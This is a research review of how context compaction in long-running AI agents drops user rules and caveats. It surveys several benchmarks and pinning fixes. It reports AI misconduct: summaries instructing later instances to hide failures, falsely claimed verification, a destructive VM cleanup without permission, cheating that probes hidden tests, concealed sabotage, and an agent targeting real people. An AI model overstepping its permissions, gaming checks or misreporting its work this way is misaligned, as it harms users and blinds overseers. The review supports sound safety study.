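CompAct-Bench compacts each run once, so it doesn't measure the effects of repeated compaction, which a real run may go through. Most of its runs are also short. The full history averages 8,800 tokens for coding, 35,300 for research and 122,800 for workspace tasks, and most runs would never have reached the compaction threshold in Anthropic's server-side default. At the early coding cut, the compactor received about 2,300 tokens of history and had roughly 230 for its summary. A compactor in a real long run usually has thousands of tokens for its summary, which leaves more room for caveats.

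*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) separates the effect of switching agents from the effects of single and repeated compression. A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had done the earlier work. When a writer with the full record had to fit its knowledge into 300 characters, the next agent scored 0.72 to 0.92 marks lower than one given the record. Repeated compression caused the largest loss overall. For the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it lowered the score by 0.81 marks, or 40% of the total loss, and a single compression lowered it by about as much.

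This supports the argument that each further boundary does more damage. However, the test used the environments where the loss was greatest, and 300 characters is far less than an ordinary summary allows. It also measured knowledge of an environment, so the result could differ for caveats.

Information can also remain in a summary and still lose influence. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) held the agent's decision point fixed and varied its context. The agent received the full history, the old summary with recent events word for word, a new summary covering those events, or the old summary alone. The experimenters sampled 24 next actions under each condition. Recent events that should have changed the agent's plan had a weaker or distorted effect once they were summarized. If the same holds for caveats, an agent could receive "live service not connected"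 in its summary and still act as if the service worked.

Comparisons of this kind isolate the harm from a single compaction better than final success rates do. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) uses paired replays, which provide a counterfactual outcome at each compaction boundary, to test whether the agent's earlier behavior predicts where compaction will do harm. It finds only a modest effect, so a developer can't rely on recent behavior to pick a safe moment to compact.

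### Whether a known shortcut survives a summary

No published experiment appears to have taken an agent history with a known shortcut, whether planted or naturally occurring, and measured whether the summary still discloses it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) identifies runs in which agents broke a rule and checks whether the summary kept the rule, but not whether it disclosed the violation. *Slipstream* (2026) checks summaries against the agent's next steps, so it would not detect that a caveat was missing if the agent was already ignoring it.

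*CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model on runs that include compaction and uses a judge to score how well summaries preserve "key failures, diagnoses, and rejected approaches". The average score was 3.38 out of 5 without this training and 3.48 with it. Scores for preserving the task's requirements rose more, from 3.67 to 4.00. A summary could score low for omitting a shortcut or an ordinary bug, so the averages don't show how often summaries disclose shortcuts.

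Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, planted caveats rather than shortcuts. He wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in a bracketed aside such as "(unconfirmed)" and the other with it in a labeled field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model compressed each claim along with filler notes, and another model that saw only the result judged whether the claim was still qualified. In the main runs, the limit for eight notes was either 25 or 12 words.

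Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 14.4% of cases when it was written as an aside and in 30.3% when it was in a labeled field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 40.8% and 56.1%. With the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28% of the claims with asides into plain facts and dropped another 52% entirely. When the doubt was in a field, Haiku turned 11% of the claims into plain facts.

A summary would hide a shortcut if it turned a claim with a caveat into a plain fact, and Kwon shows that ordinary compression can do this with no intent to conceal. The rates probably don't transfer to agent summaries. In an earlier trial with looser limits, the strongest model kept every caveat in both forms. An earlier version with only ten claims also found no reliable difference between the forms, so an independent replication would be useful.

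Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, comes closest in design because a ledger, separate from the agent's own account, recorded which actions the agent was allowed to take. Agents did synthetic record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, then summarized their work. A successor continued from each summary without the original request, and two AI readers compared the summaries with the ledger.

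On the main set of new tasks, 0.1% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% by gpt-oss-20b claimed a permission that the agent didn't have. Another 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively, contained a restriction that didn't exist. These are minimum figures, because the AI readers saw only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. The labels are also uncertain, because a human who read 60 items agreed only moderately with the AI readers and found more unsupported claims than they did.

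Chu then restarted the successors from the same point, with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Where the summary had included a false permission, unauthorized actions fell from 24 in 120 runs to 7. Successors given the full history took no unauthorized actions. In one case, an approver had agreed to a rename and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary included only the agreement. The successor made the rename in two of four runs, and in none of four after that sentence was replaced.

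A similar error could make a shortcut look like a legitimate workaround, for instance if a summary recorded that the user had approved fixed exchange rates when the user had ruled them out. But the effect in Chu's experiment is uncertain. Chu pooled the 120 runs after seeing the results, and the whole reduction came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task. In a later set of 48 runs, the same edit reduced unauthorized actions only from 17 to 11. The main experiments also used small models, with at most 21 billion parameters.

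*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a naturally occurring example in Claude Code. The system killed a command that had timed out, and the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions accepted the result without rerunning the command, even after a change of model. The paper describes how the error occurs and spreads, but a single case doesn't show how often it happens.

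Some summaries go further and instruct the next instance to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. Chu cites a report in which OpenAI describes such summaries, written during the training of two models. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of the summaries from one model and 0.27% from the other, and said that better grading lowered the rate in later training runs. Those rates cover summaries that encouraged deception during training. They exclude summaries that dropped an honest caveat by accident, and they don't show how often either problem would occur in deployed agents' summaries.

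## Experiments on whether the user's rules survive compaction

A summary can drop the rule that made a step a shortcut, as happened to "Don't use fixed rates" in the invoicing example. If the summary omits the user's instruction "do not edit the tests", the agent may be more willing to rewrite a failing test, and it has no reason to add a caveat for later readers. Experiments have found that compactors often drop such rules, but the results differ on how often this happens and how much harm follows.

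### Breaking a rule after one summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents break a rule once a summary has replaced the message that stated it. (This is Shiyang Chen, who did not work on CompAct-Bench.) Each test session has three parts:

1. a turn that states a rule, such as never sending email outside the company's domain;
2. a series of harmless task turns that lengthen the history;
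3. a request that would naturally break the rule, such as emailing a draft contract to an outside lawyer.

The agent responds to the last request with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Five of the nine rules are company policies that a model couldn't guess, such as a 100-dollar spending limit. The other four are safety norms that models often follow without instruction, such as not deleting a production database.

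Chen ran seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, 27 times each under every condition.

| What the agent had in its context | Violations, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% | 33% and 63% |
| The rule, in the full history | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| A summary of the history that contained the rule | 30% | 0% and 59% |
| The same kind of summary, plus the rule word for word | 0% | 0% and 0% |

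Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of the safety norms by only 6. The rule "Do not edit the tests" probably belongs with the company policies, because editing tests is a normal part of programming and nothing in a model's training would make it refuse.

The summaries were very short. When Chen varied the word limit from 300 down to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compactors in real harnesses can usually write longer summaries, such as the two or three thousand tokens in Anthropic's example, but they also have far more history to summarize. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

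Chen also tested the memory components of some existing agent frameworks, with 20 runs of each. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 65% of runs with a summarizing component built in LangGraph, 95% with one from LangMem, and 100% with an AutoGen component that discards the oldest messages.

### Deletion or inattention

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, because models tend to overlook details in long inputs. Chen cites work by Gamage (2026) in which models followed rules about what not to do less as a conversation grew, even without compaction.

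To tell the two causes apart, Chen gave GLM-5.1 the same request with three different contexts. With the full 5,900-token history, which included the rule, the model never broke it. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen restored the rule to that summary, violations fell to zero. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its deletion caused the violations.

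Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue from it, with 15 runs for each pairing. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it in 47% of runs with its own summaries and in 7% with GLM's. An agent's record of following rules in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in a harness with a different compactor.

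This test rules out inattention only for a short history of 5,900 tokens. A real agent may accumulate 100,000 or more before its first compaction.

### How many rules compactors keep

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used histories of that length. The researchers first recreated an incident reported in February 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its context was compacted. In their version, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete. The user added "don't act until I tell you to".

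The harness compacted the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary had omitted the user's instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because all 100 continued from the same 20 summaries, only five of which kept the instruction.

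Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, CONPACT. (An earlier version of the paper, *Lost in Compaction*, called it COMPINT.) They took 50 long histories each from ordinary chat, agents using tools, and long research tasks. They added one of 15 instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", to the first user message of each history. A model judged whether the compacted text still contained the instruction. A person who judged 50 of the same cases without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it every time.

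The compactors kept 17% of the instructions on average, unweighted across eight set-ups and three settings, but the set-ups differed greatly. The two that write no summary kept almost nothing. One of these keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less important words. Four set-ups with freely downloadable models kept 9% on average, and two with GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%. The best single result was 98%, for GPT-5.4-mini on research tasks, but with the same prompt it kept only 7% in chat. A developer who uses a strong compactor may therefore lose far less than the average 83%, or slightly more, depending on the setting.

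Wang and colleagues also tested whether the next model followed the instructions. In one version, gpt-oss-120b received a request and a set of tools and could respond as it liked. It complied with six of the instructions:

- 28% of the time when the history had never contained the instruction;
- 32% of the time after compaction;
- 73% of the time with the full history, including the instruction;
- nearly always when the instruction appeared again after the summary.

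After compaction, the model therefore did little better than if the user had never given the instruction. It didn't follow the instruction reliably with the full history either, so inattention also matters at this length. A summary with the instruction repeated at the end worked better than the full history.

### What makes a rule more likely to survive

The compaction prompt matters, but no prompt worked well everywhere. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", while Anthropic's short default does not mention constraints. On research tasks, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions with OpenClaw's prompt and 26% with Anthropic's. In chat, it kept 7% with OpenClaw's and 28% with Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues also added a line to Anthropic's prompt telling the compactor to preserve every standing instruction from the user. In chat, this raised retention from 1% to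 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for a Qwen model.

The compactors' retention reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool use and fell as the history grew towards 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew, so they had to fit more material into the same few hundred tokens.

Rules stated late survived compaction more often than rules stated early. With tool-using histories and OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. A rule that the user gives only once, at the start of a project, is therefore more likely to be lost. Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions survive more often when they are close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end.

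Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive compaction by changing how they word it. Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of the instruction raised retention from 24% to 38% in one set-up and from 9% to 22% in another. Repeating it also helped, but the gains leveled off after about 30 repetitions.

Compactors were worst at keeping instructions about how to work, such as always searching the web before answering. "Run the full test suite before you report that you are done" is another such instruction, and if it were lost, an untested feature would look finished.

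### Keeping the rules outside the summary

The rules are lost when a model rewrites the history, so Chen keeps them out of that step. In "constraint pinning", the harness stores the rules in a separate list, inserts the list word for word after every compaction, and checks that the rules are still present. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It still worked when the harness pinned 15 other rules alongside the relevant one.

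Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. Chen also found that someone who can add text to an agent's context can make a rule more likely to disappear. Pinning prevents most but not all of the resulting violations.

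The harness has to insert the rules after every compaction, because restoring them once has little lasting effect. In Saha's test of repeated compaction with ten invented facts, an agent's search accidentally brought all ten back into its context. The next two summaries included them, but the third had none of them. In a second version, the harness supplied the facts from a separate store, and the agent had all ten after each of 138 compactions.

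Pinning also requires the harness to identify the rules. In each of Chen's sessions, the rule has a turn of its own, whereas real users mention rules in passing. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the planted instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

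That model might still miss the rules that matter most for shortcuts. It is prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and keep only those that would still apply to an unrelated question several turns later. "Don't use fixed rates", which came as part of a request for euro totals, could easily fail that test. A harness would have to keep the whole request to be sure of preserving that rule.

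Existing harnesses protect some rules, depending on where the user states them. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which compaction usually leaves unchanged. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 points when it was in the agent's memory.

In Claude Code, the project's main instruction file reloads after every compaction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), instruction files in subfolders and rules that apply only to certain paths are lost when the conversation is summarized, and reload when the agent next opens a matching file. A rule attached to the tests folder would come back when the agent opens a test. A rule that the user typed during the conversation has no copy on disk to reload.

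*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex keeps the user's most recent messages up to a token limit. Codex's compaction prompt also tells the compactor to include "Important context, constraints, or user preferences", as quoted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Once newer messages have used up the limit, an early rule's survival depends on that line of the prompt.

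### Long benchmarks where compaction hardly changes the score

The experiments so far use short staged sessions or histories stitched together from other conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports tests on tasks that take agents hours, in which compaction often made no measurable difference to the result. The experimenters used one harness, OpenCode, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

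- PaperBench, in which the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch;
- ProgramBench, in which it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see;
- PostTrainBench, in which it has ten hours to improve a small language model through further training.

The experimenters first varied the token count at which the harness compacts, from 160,000 to 380,000. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted 15 and 28 times per run on average. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were similar at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini rarely compacted, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of compaction.

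They then compared five methods at the lowest setting. The table gives the PaperBench results, where the differences were largest.

| Method | Change in PaperBench score from the default |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes a summary (default) | GPT-5.4 scored 0.59, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.38 |
| The harness also clears old tool results | Little change for any model |
| The harness also saves the full history in a file that the agent can read | Little change for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell to about 0.24 |
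| The harness removes old reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43; the other two did not fall |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; no clear change for Claude Opus 4.6 |

No method, including the one that saved the full history, beat the default by more than the margin of error on any of the three benchmarks. The experimenters used only a handful of tasks from each benchmark and ran each task only twice per setting, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

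A saved copy of the old conversation adds little to the score because these tasks have a fixed goal and the agent's progress is in its files, as in CompAct-Bench's coding tasks. A reviewer could still use the copy to find the original rules and see which steps the agent took.

### Lost rules in the same benchmarks

Although scores stayed stable, the summaries omitted more of the user's rules as runs went on. ProgramBench's instructions forbid the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting anything other than its own implementation. These rules appear only in the first user message, which OpenCode's summary replaces. On average, the first summary of a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the compaction prompt told the model to include constraints that should persist.

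Omissions varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 2.7 and omitted all three in 80% of its summaries. The GPT models produced most of the late summaries, so some of the increase in omissions over a run reflects which models compact most often.

These figures also suggest that a caveat does not have the same independent chance of surviving each boundary. About 69% of the rules survived the first summary. If each rule had an independent 69% chance of surviving every later summary, fewer than 3% would remain after ten. About 36% did, even though the models that drop the most rules produced most of the later summaries. Rules that survive the first summary seem to have a good chance of surviving later ones.

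The experimenters also studied 44 real Claude Code sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. They extracted 269 user instructions given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% overall. They lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone, a category that would include "Do not edit the tests".

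### Why the results differ

| Test | Rules | Compactor | Share of rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONPACT, planted | 15 invented instructions | Small and mid-sized models, and two methods without a summary | 17% on average |
| CONPACT, natural | 126 rules from real software bug reports and requests | The same, without GPT-5.4-mini | 1% to 29% |
| ProgramBench, first summary | Three rules against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 69% |
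| SWE-chat | 269 instructions from real users | Claude Code | 81% |

A compactor can easily dismiss planted rules, because each chat history in CONPACT combines about 128 separate conversations and an instruction from the first one can look out of date by the end. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, such as "just ignore the runtime errors" of a certain kind. Most compactors kept these rules more often than planted ones, partly because agents sometimes repeated the rule as they worked. But no compactor kept more than 29% of them, so the artificial rules don't fully explain the poor retention.

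The definition of a rule also differs. More than a third of the SWE-chat instructions describe features to build, which compactors nearly always keep because the next steps depend on them. CONPACT counts only conditions on how the agent pursues the task's goal, not the goal itself. When only instructions about what to leave alone are counted, the SWE-chat figure falls from 81% to 63%, close to the ProgramBench result.

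Retention also depends on whether the harness keeps the user's request word for word. The histories behind CONPACT's natural rules contain only one user message, so a harness that keeps the original request, as Inspect does, would have preserved all of those rules. Chen and colleagues also kept the original request in CompAct-Bench, whereas the ProgramBench agents had only the summary.

Busch and colleagues found far less trouble with newer models. They planted facts and standing rules in sessions of 35 to 212 turns, which they ran through Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and their own harness. They report that every model performed at ceiling on the memory probes. One of their rules was to end every reply with a given code. An agent that follows this rule has the code in its recent messages as a reminder, which it would not have for a rule like "do not edit the tests".

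Finally, most task scores don't reflect whether the agent broke a rule. PaperBench grades the agent's code, and the experimenters had no way to check it for violations. On the other two benchmarks, they rescored each run, giving zero to any that had broken a rule. The original scores stayed level as the number of compactions rose, but the rescored results fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. This doesn't show that compaction caused the drop, because longer runs have both more compactions and more chances to break a rule.

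### Whether agents break the rules that summaries drop

Chen's 30% applies to agents that receive a request designed to break the missing rule. In ordinary work, a dropped rule may never become relevant again, as happened with half of the 48 dropped SWE-chat instructions that the experimenters could follow up. Agents violated 7 of the other 24 (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 relevant instructions that the summary had kept (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

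On ProgramBench, the experimenters checked whether agents broke each of the three rules between one compaction and the next. They excluded runs in which the agent had already broken a rule before its first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the latest summary had omitted it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. This difference could again be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access.

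These numbers are consistent with Chen's. They suggest that losing a rule does harm mainly when the easiest next step would break it, such as when an agent cannot get a test to pass. Agents are also more likely to take shortcuts at those moments. Neither long-run analysis examines such moments separately, so averaging over thousands of uneventful stretches could hide a much larger effect in them.

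Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs on the two main ProgramBench tasks. In 10 of them it did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The paper's main text states that cheating generally began before the first compaction, but its appendix shows this only for Claude. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 21 such runs between them, and in 15 of these the first violation followed a summary that had omitted the rule. Their summaries omitted most rules, so this timing does not show that the omissions caused the violations.

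When an agent breaks a rule before the summary drops it, the loss of the rule cannot have caused the violation but can still help to hide it. The experimenters also suggest that cheating may cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it in the summary.

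## What agents write about their own shortcuts

A compactor can copy a caveat into a summary only if the agent wrote one. If the agent never mentioned a shortcut, the compactor has to detect it from the commands, code and tool results. Tests of recent models have found that agents often leave shortcuts out of their messages to users, sometimes after calling the same steps cheating in their private reasoning. The rate depends heavily on the model, and the available figures don't show what it is in ordinary projects that last for days.

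### Forecasts of overstated work

OpenAI forecasts how a new model will behave with a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the steps for ChatGPT:

1. OpenAI samples past conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models.
2. It removes the last reply and has the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write its own reply to the same history.
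3. An automated grader labels the replies for problems, such as misrepresenting whether work is complete.
4. OpenAI repeats the simulation with GPT-5.5 writing the replies, and compares the two rates.

From this comparison, OpenAI forecast that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. These are relative changes, so a 30% drop could mean a fall from 100 cases to 70 in every 100,000 replies, or from 10 to 7.

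The forecast is rough. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real replies, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, about the size of the forecast change. But comparing two simulations should cancel the errors they share. OpenAI also tested many kinds of behavior without correcting for the number of tests, and used a threshold at which about one in ten unchanged behaviors would appear to have changed.

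The method also tests one reply at a time. Sol writes that reply to continue a conversation GPT-5.5 had, so the forecast is weak evidence about how candidly Sol reports after hundreds of its own steps.

For long runs, OpenAI's simulation of coding work inside the company is more relevant. It starts partway through real tasks, and a separate model imitates the tools' output, using a copy of the code as it stood at that point. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A monitor then graded each final turn for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4.

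Sol took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size in real internal use of Sol, though it describes the absolute rates as low. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause.

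The increase doesn't show that Sol misreports its coding work more often, because OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehavior, and a false "tests pass" would usually fall below severity 3. The system card forecasts less overclaiming in ChatGPT and an increase in severe misbehavior in coding, but gives no comparable forecast for overclaiming in coding, the behavior that matters most for summaries of long runs.

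### Claims of verification that never happened

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the fixed exchange rate in the invoicing program. Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script just assigned the known answer and that the integral Sol had cited never produced the result.

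The false claim was in the draft, which is part of the environment state, so it would have survived any compaction. A compactor with Sol's private reasoning could have found evidence that the claim was false, but one with only the draft would have copied "verified" into the summary.

In another example, the user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work on one of them. If the context had been summarized between the cleanup and the admission, the summary could have recorded the cleanup as complete without mentioning the possible loss.

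*Claude Opus 4.8*, by Zvi, lists similar failures by an Anthropic model. The model fabricated a check of which model was associated with a transcript, and it claimed to be looking after pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) when it wasn't. A handoff note that repeated the second claim would lead the next instance to leave the pull requests alone. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

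### Cheating that changes the score

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness.

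In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
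| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, but the gap between them shows how much a missing caveat can matter. Someone whose record listed every passing submission as a solved task would arrive at the estimate in the last row, which is more than 20 times as long as the first. METR also notes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

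METR adds that the incidents OpenAI reported to it include attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. If an agent wrote such an instruction into a summary or handoff note, it would be asking the next instance to keep the evidence hidden, which goes further than omitting a caveat. OpenAI had already found summaries written during training that contained instructions to hide failures. METR doesn't say how many newer incidents there were, or whether any of the instructions appeared in a summary.

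METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported these incidents. METR expects OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power, but warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

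### What agents say when asked

Before an agent's history is compacted, asking it whether it took any shortcuts isn't a reliable way to find them, according to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules limit how it may search. No prompt encouraged the models to cheat. A separate model reviewed each trajectory for actions that were out of scope or that the rules prohibited.

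Every model that Britain's safety institute tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. OpenAI's system card reports 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5 on the same kind of test.

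When UK AISI asked the models about their behavior, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some mentioned the action but called it acceptable. UK AISI thinks the models may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

When a model describes its cheating as acceptable, the compactor gets an accurate description of the action with no caveat. The summary might then read "found the answer in a published solution". A reader who doesn't also have the rules might not recognize this as a shortcut.

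An agent's private reasoning is often no better as a source. UK AISI found that models frequently cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before the cheating action. A compactor that read all of Opus 4.7's reasoning would usually find no admission of cheating to include in its summary.

### Admissions that stay in the private reasoning

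A different problem is that an agent may recognize its shortcut and keep it from the user. UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores, which creates a strong incentive to cheat. According to OpenAI's summary of the results in the system card, Sol often downplayed or omitted its cheating when it described its solution to the user, even though it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning. In some cases it also appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

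The system card gives no percentages for this test, and users don't typically tell agents to reach an impossible score. But a similar situation is common, in which a user unknowingly asks for something the agent cannot do, such as connecting to a service without an access key.

OpenAI found a related pattern in its own tests, where the tools were unreliable or the coding task was impossible. It reviewed cases in which the agent misled the user and a monitor reading only the reasoning missed it. In these cases, Sol noted in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable, but often treated the problem as temporary, considered workarounds, or planned to be open with the user. Its final response might then present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been made.

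Even candid reasoning can mislead a compactor. If Sol's reasoning includes a plan to tell the user that the tests never ran, the compactor might record that the user knows. It has to check the final message to find out whether Sol told the user.

### Giving a model a run that has already gone wrong

UK AISI has also tested what models do when they take over a run in which misconduct has already begun. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. The institute found no confirmed cases in which a model started on its own to sabotage the research, that is, to do it badly on purpose.

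In the continuation test, the experimenters create the problem first:

1. A separate model generates a realistic run in which the agent reasons about sabotaging the research and begins to do so.
2. The experimenters cut the run off at some point.
3. They give the tested model everything up to the cut as its task history, and let it continue.
4. They check whether it points out and corrects the earlier sabotage or actively continues it.

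This is close to a handoff, and UK AISI notes that one model could inherit another's run in a research environment that uses several models. But the tested model can see the earlier actions, often along with the reasoning behind them, while a fresh instance with a progress note usually has far less. The test therefore measures whether a model will disclose a problem it can see, not whether it would find one that the note left out.

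When a model continued the sabotage, UK AISI also compared the model's reasoning with its output to the user. The last column gives the share of these runs in which the model reasoned about sabotage but did not disclose it in its output.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Hid it from the user when continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5% to 8% |
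| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to measure |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | No published figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | No published figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 1% | 76% |

The figures for the GPT models come from OpenAI's system card. UK AISI had access to the full private reasoning of Sol but not of the two older GPT models, which makes comparisons between Sol and the older models less reliable. For the Claude models, the last column covers only runs whose inherited history included reasoning about sabotage.

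How often a model continues the sabotage does not reliably predict whether the model hides it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 continued the sabotage more often than Sol but seldom concealed it. Multiplying Sol's two percentages suggests that it continued and hid the sabotage in roughly 0.8% of all runs. The same calculation gives about 4.6% for Mythos Preview, if its 65% concealment rate applies to every run in which it continued the sabotage. Sol's 76% concealment rate may rest on few runs, because Sol continued the sabotage in only about 1% of all runs.

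The results apply only loosely to shortcuts. Sabotage is deliberate harm to the work, whereas agents usually take shortcuts to finish tasks they can't otherwise complete. Shortcuts could therefore be much more common than sabotage, and agents may be more likely to consider them acceptable and mention them openly. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview concealed so much more than the other Claude models. All the Claude models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may behave differently in real projects.

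### Resuming from a summary that repeats the agent's excuse

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), another UK AISI investigation, used actual compaction summaries from a July 2026 incident. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated target in a cybersecurity test, but instead tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

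The researchers took the history up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and compacted it with the same process as the original test. The summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which misdescribed real people as simulated. The mistaken excuse was already in the history, so the compactor had no honest caveat to drop. But the next instance would have read the excuse as a fact about the task. Similarly, in the invoicing example, an agent might guess that fixed rates are acceptable for a demonstration, and the summary might then describe the program as a demonstration.

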